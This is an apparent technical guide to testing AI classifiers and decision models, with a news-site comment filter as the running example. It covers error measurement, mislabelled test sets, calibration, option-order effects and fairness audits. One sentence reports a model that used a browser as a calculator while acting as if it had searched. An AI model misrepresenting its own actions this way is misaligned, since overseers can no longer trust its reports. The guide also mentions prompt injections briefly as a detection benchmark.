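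Suppose 250,000 of the comments left up have middling scores and include 4,000 of the 5,000 misses. The other 4.68 million have very low scores and include the remaining 1,000 misses. The tester could label 2,000 removed comments, 4,000 from the middling group and 4,000 from the very low group. The margin of error on precision would shrink from about 8 percentage points to 2, and the sample from the middling group would include about 64 misses to study.

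Misses in the lowest band are still hard to measure. The tester would expect to find about one, and each miss found would represent 1,170 comments. Even if the tester found none among the 4,000 labeled comments, the rule of three would still allow for about 3,500 misses a day. But skipping the band would hide the model's confident mistakes, as with a cascade.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. It is more likely to sample items that have more views and higher risk scores from existing models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). The estimate then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be sampled, so the selection doesn't distort the result. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times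 as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Favouring high scores too strongly when choosing the sample widens the margin of error. In a simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. This happens because a few items that were very unlikely to be chosen carry a very large weight if they enter the sample.

### Wrong labels in the test set

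All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose a tester has 10,000 random comments, 100 of them abusive, and the labellers mislabel 1% of each kind. They will label 99 harmless comments as abusive and one abusive comment as harmless. A perfect filter would then catch only 99 of the 198 comments labelled abusive, so its measured recall would be 50%.

The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. If the tester knows the labellers' error rates, a formula from medical screening can correct the measured share of abusive comments. It subtracts the labellers' false positive rate from the measured share, then divides the result by their recall minus their false positive rate. In the example, (1.98% − 1%) / (99% −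 1%) gives the true share of 1%. The formula corrects only the overall share and doesn't show which labels are wrong.

Real test sets often have more wrong labels than that. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. The estimated rate was 2.9% for a set of film reviews and 3.9% for a set of Amazon reviews.

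Labels for abuse can be much less accurate, partly because people disagree about what counts as abuse. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports an error rate of 48.7% in a hate speech dataset. Its guidelines took into account the speaker and context, such as whether a writer was reclaiming a slur. Many of the reported errors may therefore reflect a different definition of hate speech rather than careless work.

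The closest evidence for a news site comes from *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments in German newspapers. Four experienced annotators relabelled 91 comments from the test set, and each disagreed with the existing label on between 16 and 26 of them. Only five comments had labels that all four considered wrong. From this, *Digital Guardians* estimated that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 test comments had wrong labels, or 5% to 6%. The annotators also marked between 18 and 45 of the 91 comments as impossible to judge properly without more context. The site has to decide what the filter should do with such comments before anyone can say whether it was right.

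A quick way to find wrong labels is to check the cases where the model's output differs from the label. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier appeared to be wrong on 597 of 1,922 texts. Two researchers reviewed these and judged 335 of the labels (56.1%) to be problematic. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

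These results are also a reason not to build a test entirely from cases that earlier models failed, since many of those cases will have wrong labels. But if the tester corrects only the labels that the filter disagrees with, the filter will look more accurate than it is, because cases where the filter and the label are both wrong will still count as successes. The tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the filter and the label agree.

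### Using a large model to label cases

A large model can label far more comments than people can. According to Dobi and colleagues, labelling with a language model cut Pinterest's costs more than tenfold, at a quality comparable to human review. Pinterest still checks the model against people. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Golden Set" of cases labelled by subject experts that serves as the reference.

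*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the trade-off. A small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, and a large set of machine labels gives a biased one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine them. The tester has the large model label a big sample and people label a small random part of it. The difference between the two on the shared part then serves as a correction:

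estimate = machine result on the big sample + (human result − machine result on the small sample)

Suppose the site wants to estimate the filter's precision, the share of removed comments that are abusive. A large model labels 50,000 removed comments and classes 70% as abusive. People label 1,000 of the 50,000 and class 65% as abusive, while the model classes 71% of the same 1,000 as abusive. The model's figure is 6 percentage points higher than the human one, so the site subtracts 6 points from 70% and estimates the precision at 64%. If the people and the model disagree on 10% of the comments, the margin of error is about 2 points, compared with 3 points for the human labels alone. Without the model, the site would need about 2,260 human labels to get the same margin of error.

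*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor labelling model fails to make the estimate more precise but does not bias it. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) automatically sets the weight given to the machine labels, and is essentially never less precise than using the human labels alone.

The guarantee holds only if the machine labels are independent of the data used for the correction. If the site adjusts its labelling prompt until the machine labels agree with those 1,000 human labels, the correction will be too small. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it carries over any mistakes in them. And it needs some human labels, which TypeSafe's own test of Jev did not have.

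### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show whether the true rate is zero or just below the bound. Researchers have tried to forecast these undetected failures from small tests, mostly for chat models. A chat model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a question it refuses in a test has some probability of getting a harmful answer later.

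Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each question in a test set. They found that the highest probability rises regularly with the number of questions. Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test, converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such questions are. It then extends the line to the number of questions expected in use. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for failures the test may never have shown, but a site that forecasts 50 errors a day could still have 500.

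The forecast also relies on only ten values, so it can change with the particular questions in the test. The method assumes that questions in use resemble those in the test, which is not true when people adapt their attacks. The researchers never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test, but the comment filter handles 5,000 times as many comments in a day as a test of 1,000.

Measuring very small probabilities also takes many replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for several small open models. The method requires access to the model's parameters and relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful replies.

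A classifier normally gives the same comment the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. Jones and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiment in their work, in which a chat model chose between two answers under thousands of different instructions. They forecast the highest probability of the bad answer with an average error of 0.05. In the harder cases, where that probability had never passed 0.5 in the test, the error was 0.14. A tester could try the same method with the scores of harmless comments, to forecast how often one will exceed 0.8, but would first need to check it on real comments.

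A more direct approach is to replay real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the failures. With about 700,000 samples, they calculated that they could detect new kinds of failure that occur in at least 0.003% of cases. This threshold is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they required each kind of failure to appear at least ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

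The forecasts were usually within a factor of five of the rates measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one rather than from changes in what users asked.

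Replay is easier for a comment filter because the site can run last month's comments through a new version without simulating a conversation. It should run them through the whole pipeline, including the steps that clean and shorten the text, or it risks the same kind of mismatch. Replay will still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. At 5 million comments a day, a filter with that failure rate would make a mistake about every other day. Ruling out a rate that high with the rule of three would take 30 million error-free cases, or every comment for six days.

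## Checking whether the model's probabilities can be acted on

The formula that put the comment filter's removal threshold at 0.8 works only if the model is well calibrated. Sellers of decision models encourage customers to assume this. TypeSafe says it trains Jev to make calibrated decisions, and OpenAI recommends setting thresholds on the answers from its Decisions API. A deployer can test the model's calibration on the labelled comments it used to measure the error rates.

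### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the labelled comments into bins by score, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width. For each bin, the tester compares the average score with the share of comments that are abusive. The ECE is the average difference, with each bin weighted by the number of comments in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share abusive in bin b|

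Here n_b is the number of comments in bin b, and N is the total. The table shows an invented test of 10,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, with only three bins to keep the sum short.

| Score | Comments | Abusive | Average score | Share abusive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,800 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

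The ECE is 0.98 × 0.019 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.024. It is this low only because 98% of the weight comes from comments in the lowest bin, which the filter was never going to remove. Without that bin, the ECE would be 0.25. Only 70% of the comments the filter does remove, those scored above 0.8, are abusive.

Real models show the same effect. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, put yes/no questions to three decision models and measured an ECE of 3 to 9 percentage points. Excluding answers with a probability below 0.1 raised the ECE to between 8 and 18 points. A tester should therefore check the bins around the threshold, whatever the overall ECE.

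Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero in a finite test. If 100 comments each have a 90% chance of being abusive, the number that are abusive will typically differ from 90 by two or three. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for decision models, allows for this by simulating what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same cases. With 500 cases, the simulated ECE ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 depending on the question, so an ECE of 0.04 could be due to chance on one question but reflect a serious fault on another.

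A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a filter gives every abusive comment a score between 0.2 and 0.4, and every harmless one a score below 0.1. It ranks the comments perfectly, with an AUC of 100%, but at a threshold of 0.8 it removes nothing. Good calibration is not enough either. If 1% of comments are abusive, a filter that gives every comment a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it doesn't separate abusive comments from harmless ones.

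A model that ranks well but is badly calibrated is fairly easy to repair. The site could move the threshold to 0.15, or it could rescale the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw number z by a constant before converting it to a probability. The tester chooses the constant that best fits the labelled cases. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75. Neither repair changes the order of the comments, so neither helps a model whose scores don't separate abusive comments from harmless ones.

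### Jev's probabilities on public datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 public datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15, so price should not prevent anyone from running such a test.

Jev's multiple-choice probabilities were mostly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 over 22 datasets combined. Where the probabilities were off, they were nearly always too high, and calibration was worst on tasks that Jev often got wrong. On a set of messages labelled with six emotions, Jev was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.279.

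The yes/no probabilities were less reliable. For requests with a single question about a text, they were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when the right answer was yes 51.8% of the time. For requests with many questions about one text, they were much too high, averaging 0.209 when the right answer was yes only 4.1% of the time.

Both errors worsened the results at a fixed threshold of 0.5. One of the datasets contains prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a model that reads it. Everything Jev flagged was an injection, but it caught only half of them. Its AUC was 98.2%, so a lower threshold would probably have caught most of the rest with few false alarms. The published figures imply that only about 56 of the dataset's 116 texts were harmless, so although Jev flagged none of these, its false positive rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of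 three.

Jev had the opposite problem with unfair contract terms, where each request asked about eight types of term at once. With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 0.50. When Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each question, the score on new clauses rose to 0.75. On another dataset, with 28 emotion labels, half of the tuned thresholds were above 0.86. No single threshold would have suited both the injections and these tasks.

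Tuning the threshold can also fail. When Jev had to find void clauses in German consumer contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold, and the F1 score stayed at 0.20. With an AUC of 78.4%, Jev did not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to work. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model in the same study, tuning slightly lowered the score for detecting jailbreaks because the threshold that suited the 1,000 examples did not suit the new cases.

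Jev's confidence was still a good guide to which answers needed review. On a task that sorts bank customers' requests into 77 categories, accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% on the half of the answers with the highest confidence. This supports sending comments to a moderator when Jev's confidence is low. On the emotion labels, however, accuracy was only 73.3% even on the half with the highest confidence.

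### Comparing the model with the base rate

A model should at least make better decisions than a rule that ignores the input and always acts on the base rate. For the comment filter, the average chance of abuse is 1% and the threshold is 0.8, so the rule is to leave everything up. The invented filter with the ECE of 0.024 fails this test. It removes 30 harmless comments and misses 30 abusive ones, which adds up to 150 units of harm under the editors' weighting. Leaving up all 100 abusive comments causes only 100 units.

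*Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2026) makes this comparison for 13 systems, using questions whose correct probabilities follow from numbers in the text. For example, one text describes a bag of 20 tokens, 12 of them red, so the probability of drawing a red token is 0.6. The paper counts a decision as wrong if the model's probability and the correct one fall on different sides of the threshold, and it tests five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule that ignored the text was wrong 13.9% of the time.

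Three of the 13 systems made more wrong decisions than the rule with both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. One was d1, a commercial model from Liquid AI, and the other two were open models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. gpt-6-luna, the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, did worse than the rule only with multiple-choice questions, where 16.5% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 0.1% for yes/no questions. A customer who tested it with yes/no questions and then deployed it with multiple-choice ones would not have seen this problem in testing.

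Most of the failures came from bad calibration rather than from failing to pick up the information in the text. All ten commercial systems gave higher probabilities to more likely events in both formats. Zhou and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on half of the bags, and with it 12 of the 13 systems beat the rule on the other half in at least one format.

These tasks are harder than most real ones in that they require arithmetic on counts, which TypeSafe tells customers not to use Jev for, so the error rates don't carry over to comments. The question format that did better on these tasks doesn't carry over either. The researchers also tested the models on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for whether the second sentence followed from the first, and compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. On these pairs, gpt-6-luna was more accurate with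 multiple-choice questions than with yes/no ones.

### Checking that the probabilities add up

If exactly one of several answers is right, the probabilities for them should add up to 1. A tester can check this without any labels by asking a yes/no question about each answer. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the check with invented answers about a bag of tokens:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Sum | Average error |
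|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | |
| Four yes/no questions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.075 |
| One multiple-choice question | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.150 |

The yes/no answers sum to 0.30 more than 1, so the four errors must total at least 0.30 and average at least 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. A sum far from 1 proves that the probabilities are wrong, but wrong probabilities can also sum to 1 when overestimates cancel underestimates. The multiple-choice answers sum to 1 because the software scales them, yet their average error is twice that of the yes/no answers. A model that answered 0.25 for every colour without reading the text would also produce a sum of 1.

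The check was useful for flagging inaccurate probabilities but was a poor way to choose a question format. When gpt-6-luna chose between "red" and "another colour", and so on for each colour, the sum of its probabilities differed from 1 by 1.76 on average, and the probabilities were inaccurate. But when the researchers used the check to choose between yes/no and two-way questions for nine other systems, it did no better than always choosing yes/no.

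Dividing the yes/no answers by their sum lowers the average error in the example to 0.040. Among the 13 real systems, using these rescaled answers instead of the multiple-choice ones reduced the error for 10 on the bags but increased it for five on the sentence pairs. Temperature scaling fitted on labelled sentence pairs helped all 13.

A similar check is to ask a model whether a label applies and then whether it does not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tried this on 480 pairs in *Beyond Calibration*. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read its probabilities directly from the model, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. With the direct method, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 pairs.

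Jev's probability for the same label also differed by 0.09 on average between the yes/no and multiple-choice formats. A comment could get 0.84 in one format and 0.75 in the other, and with a threshold of 0.8 the site would remove it only in the first case.

### Changing the order of the options

The order in which a request lists the options should not affect the answer. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, as part of a series of classic psychology experiments on Jev. In one task, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk entirely and another that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that option was listed last, and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

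Another experiment tested whether Jev follows a basic rule of probability, that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. For example, a person can't be more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. Jev answered the well-known version of this problem correctly all 500 times, but got a rewritten version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses.

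That percentage depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. The 15,000 responses came from 30 scenarios, each run 250 times with the options in each of two orders, so they are much closer to 30 independent cases than to 15,000. Jev was always wrong in nine scenarios and always right in eleven. In two of the others, reversing the options took it from always wrong to always right. The contrast between the famous version and the rewritten one is stronger evidence, because it shows how a public test can make a model look better than it is.

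Average accuracy can hide the effect of option order. When Deußer and colleagues reordered the options in a set of difficult exam questions, Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tracked individual answers by giving two versions of Jev 1,700 hard questions, each with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy stayed near 50%, varying by less than two points. But of the questions Jev first got right, it got 27% to 28% wrong in at least one other order. In one reversal, it lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, so the total barely changed.

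Repeating a request in the same order does not reveal this problem. Jev lost only about 9% of its initial correct answers over eight repeats. The difference between repeating and reordering was greater in 12 open models built to imitate Jev, which lost at most 1.3% of their correct answers under repetition but between 23% and 64% when the order changed.

Large language models were not always steadier. GPT-6.1-sol lost 11% of its initial correct answers across the eight orders, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost 48%. Jev lost a smaller share on easier questions, between 9% and 10% on a set where it was right about 86% of the time.

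Asking Jev in all eight orders and taking a vote raised its accuracy by only about one point. On the hard questions, Jev was wrong more than a third of the time even when it gave the same answer in every order. An answer that changes with the order is still a good reason to send a comment to a moderator.

### When several options are right

A comment containing both a threat and a slur can break two of the site's rules at once. A multiple-choice question handles this badly because the two right answers have to share a total probability of 1. Munot tested how Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna divide the total by giving them five identical copies of a right answer. Each copy should have received about 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two. Those two chose the first copy in the list between 76% and 98%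 of the time.

An example in TypeSafe's documentation uses a threshold of 0.25 to pick out several right answers. In Munot's tests, the best thresholds for lists of ten options were between 0.02 and 0.08, and even these gave exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option generally did worse, at 24% to 54%, but Munot used one threshold for all the options. Separate thresholds worked much better for the unfair contract terms, so a site that wants to know every rule a comment breaks should ask about each rule and tune a separate threshold for each.

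### Wording and the cost of acting on probabilities

Small wording changes can matter as much as the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues gave six models invented support tickets and a written rule for working out each ticket's priority. They then reworded the rule without changing its meaning. Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording. On a set of emails, replacing a question about whether the message was an attack with "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

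A change in the input can also change the model's probability without changing its answer. In the psychology experiments, describing a choice in terms of losses instead of gains raised Jev's average probability for the risky option by 34 percentage points, although it still chose the safe option 97% of the time. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that if software acts automatically only when the probability is above 80%, a drop from 83% to 77% sends the case to a person even though the preferred answer is the same.

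The most direct test of a probability is whether acting on it saves money. Sharma's group compared two ways to choose a ticket's priority from a model's probabilities, where setting a priority too low cost twice as much as setting it too high. Taking Jev's most probable answer cost 1,080 units per 10,000 tickets. Using all its probabilities to find the priority with the lowest expected cost should have been better, but it cost 2,300. Jev was underconfident, so it put too much probability on the next level up, and the calculation raised many priorities that were already right. For Kev-4B, an open model whose top answers were much less accurate, the same calculation reduced the cost from 8,980 to 5,000.

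For the emails, acting on Jev's probabilities was worse than using its top answers. A missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the formula set the threshold for flagging an email at a 1/21, or 4.8%, chance of an attack. Jev's top answer was right for at least 98.4% of the 500 emails, but it gave nearly all the genuine ones more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack, so the formula flagged 498 emails. About half of the 500 were genuine, so at least 240 of the flags were false alarms. Using the top answers would have produced at most eight mistakes, equivalent to 160 false alarms even if all eight were missed attacks.

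### Where the models did well

Jev is good at short, clear decisions in widely spoken languages. It classified 96.5% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, and sorted requests into 151 categories with 89.5% accuracy. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, it found the right passage even among 255 options, and it ranked complaints correctly by severity every time. Its answers barely changed when the same request included up to 20 other questions. It also solved nine trick puzzles in all 4,500 attempts.

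Public datasets may overstate such abilities, because the model may have seen them in training. On one large collection of exam questions, Jev was right on 94.3% of those that required calculation and 91.3% of the rest, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both open models in the comparison did worse on the calculation questions. Deußer and colleagues consider training exposure the most plausible explanation, but can't confirm it without access to the training data.

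The best result in *TypedBench* came from a much older kind of model, DistilBERT, which is a compressed version of BERT. It answered every ticket and email question correctly after training on examples from the same generator. Real comments vary far more than these template texts, so a news site should not expect a perfect score. A site with a few thousand labelled comments should still include a fine-tuned encoder in its comparison.

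### A test procedure

For the comment filter, the whole test could take five steps:

1. Label a sample of the site's own comments and divide it at random into two halves, one for choosing thresholds and one for testing. If the sample contains extra high-scoring comments, weight the results to match real traffic. Having 400 labelled comments in a bin near the threshold would put the margin of error for that bin at about 4 points.
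2. Run the comments through the pipeline with the question type, wording and options that the site will use. If the site later switches from yes/no to multiple-choice questions, it needs a new test.
3. Repeat the run with the options in different orders and the question in different words, and count how many comments would get a different decision. At 100 tokens per comment, ten runs of 10,000 comments would cost $0.42 with Jev. A fine-tuned encoder has no question or list of options to vary, so it can skip this step.
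4. On the first half, find the threshold with the lowest total cost. If it is far from the one the formula gives, the probabilities are probably miscalibrated, and the site should use the tuned threshold or rescale the scores.
5. On the second half, compare the cost of the filter's mistakes with the cost of leaving everything up. Repeat the test whenever the model's version changes.

The invented filter could still pass with a higher threshold. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 comments scored above 0.95, and 46 of those were abusive. With the threshold at 0.95, it would wrongly remove 4 comments and miss 54, for a total loss of 4 × 4 + 54 = 70 units. That is less than half the loss at 0.8, and 30 units less than with no filter.

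## Testing for unequal errors across groups, dialects and languages

A filter with an acceptable overall error rate can still be wrong far more often about some groups than others. Suppose speakers of one dialect write 10% of the harmless comments on the news site, and the filter wrongly removes 1.4% of theirs but only 0.4% of everyone else's. Of the 4,950,000 harmless comments a day, the dialect group writes 495,000 and loses 6,930. Everyone else loses 17,820. The total is 24,750, so the overall false positive rate is still 0.5%, but 28% of the wrongly removed comments come from the dialect group.

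A stricter overall limit would not prevent this. The filter could meet the site's limit of 0.23% while removing 1.4% of the dialect group's harmless comments and 0.1% of everyone else's. The site therefore needs a limit for each group, and enough labelled comments from each group to check it. A random sample of 10,000 comments would contain about 990 harmless ones in the dialect, of which the filter would remove about 14. With so few removals, the group's true rate could be between roughly 0.8% and 2.4%, so the tester should label extra comments from small groups.

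### Four measures of fairness

| Measure | How to calculate it | What fairness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | share of the group selected / share selected in the group with the highest rate | at least 0.8, under the four-fifths rule |
| False positive rate | harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases | the same rate in every group |
| Recall | sought cases caught / all sought cases | the same rate in every group |
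| Calibration within groups | among cases with score s, the share that belong to the class sought | equal to s in every group |

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of their hiring guidelines. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer may have to justify. In a 2004 experiment, two economists answered job ads with invented résumés. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with distinctively Black names and about 9.7% of those with distinctively White names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). The ratio of these rates is 0.67, below the rule's 80% threshold.

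The ratio suits decisions that select a few people from many. It is a poor measure for the comment filter, which leaves up 98.6% of the dialect group's harmless comments and 99.6% of everyone else's. The ratio of those two rates is 0.99, although the filter wrongly removes the group's harmless comments at 3.5 times the rate of everyone else's.

### Why a model cannot satisfy all four

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 in group A but only 250 in group B are qualified. A model screens them with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

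| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 150 of 750 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

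If the groups have different values of p but the same error rates, their selection rates must differ. The only exception is a model whose recall equals its false positive rate, which means it selects qualified applicants no more often than unqualified ones. The employer could lower the threshold for group B until the selection rates match, but that would make the error rates unequal.

Calibration causes a similar conflict. If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its share of qualified people, which is 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Suppose that qualified applicants score 0.8 on average and unqualified ones 0.2, whatever their group. Group A's average is then 0.50, which matches its share, but group B's is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, which is too high. To be calibrated, the model would have to give lower scores to group B's qualified applicants, its unqualified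 applicants or both. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that this conflict is avoidable only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

A deployer therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most. Removing a harmless comment harms its writer, so the site should compare the comment filter's false positive rates across groups of writers. If the concern is that the filter misses abuse aimed at some groups, the site should compare recall across the groups targeted. Recall matters most to qualified applicants, because low recall means the model rejects more of them. Calibration matters when a person acts on the score itself, as a moderator might when deciding which comments to read first.

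Testers can calculate the selection-rate ratio without knowing who was truly qualified. This is useful because an employer's records may be a bad guide to who was qualified, since they usually reflect the judgement of the managers who did the hiring. If those managers underrated group B, a model that reproduces their decisions can have equal error rates when measured against those records and still be unfair.

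### The name-swap test

The most common bias test for hiring models changes only the applicant's name. It copies the method of the economists' experiment, which researchers call a correspondence audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that standard fairness software expects labelled data from a real population and doesn't support paired tests, so a tester may have to write the code. The test takes five steps:

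1. Choose names that people reliably associate with each group, and use dozens of them so that no single name decides the result. The names should also be similarly common. When Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, changed how they matched names for frequency, it could change which race the models favoured in most comparisons.
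2. Take real documents from the pipeline and make copies that differ only in the name, plus one copy without a name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored certain résumés lower with any name than with none, and others scored them higher.
3. Make control copies with a different name from the same group, or with a trivial change to the formatting. These show how much the model reacts to any edit at all.
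4. Run every copy through the whole pipeline, including the threshold, and count the pairs in which the decision differs.
5. Check whether those differences favour one group. If b pairs favour the first group and c favour the second, the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), known as McNemar's test, exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time by chance.

Gao and colleagues applied this method to 14 generative models, each of which decided whether to call back each applicant in 24,024 pairs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points with a test statistic of about 186. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues think later training methods explain the reversal, but they tested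 only one model from 2023 and can't rule out that it was unusual.

Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in the study that clearly counts as small here, had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. Its decision changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so many applicants of both races would have got a different answer under another name. An employer who looked only at the 3-point gap would miss most of these changes, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

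The fifth step works only if the tester counts independent cases. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared how similarly embedding models represent men's and women's biographies within the same profession. A first analysis counted every pairing of a man's biography with a woman's as a separate observation, which produced up to 290 million pairs from a few thousand people. This made a difference of only 0.0046 in average similarity look highly statistically significant. Yadav corrected the analysis by comparing one score for each of 28 professions.

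With the corrected test, embedding models trained to imitate another model's output still appeared more biased than the original. But the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav adjusted for the overall geometry of the embeddings, so the test alone is weak evidence about how such training affects bias.

### A pricing test of Jev

Imperatrice and colleagues ran a name-swap test on Jev. They asked it to recommend an opening price for a car buyer, choosing from ten prices between $28,750 and $30,895. The buyer was a 30-year-old bank systems analyst in an affluent part of Chicago. They used 125 names associated with White, Black and Hispanic women and men. Each name appeared 100 times on its own and 100 times with a label such as "a Hispanic man", for a total of 25,000 responses. For each response, they averaged the ten prices, weighting each by the probability Jev gave it.

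With names alone, the six group averages differed by less than $11, and neither the Black–White nor the Hispanic–White difference was statistically clear. With the labels added, only the Black–White difference became clear. Jev's average price was $12.30 (about 0.04%) lower for Black customers than for White ones.

This is good evidence that Jev doesn't discriminate much in this scenario, but it covers only one kind of customer. The buyer is described as well paid, with financing already arranged, which may leave little for a stereotype to influence. TypeSafe also warns that Jev's scores have limited accuracy when used to estimate exact values between the levels of a scale. The test provides little evidence about how Jev would rank job applicants, which Willison hopes nobody will use it for.

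### Résumé-ranking models

Name swaps have much larger effects on embedding models that rank résumés. Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and measured how similar each résumé was to job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of the comparisons and women's names in 11.1%. These figures count every statistically significant difference, however small, so they don't mean that White applicants would get 85% of the interviews.

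One reason for the contrast with Jev is that ranking magnifies small differences that would hardly change an average price. Suppose that 100 résumés have similarities spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.72. If an applicant's name lowers the similarity by 0.001, the résumé moves down about five places, enough to drop the top-ranked résumé out of the top five.

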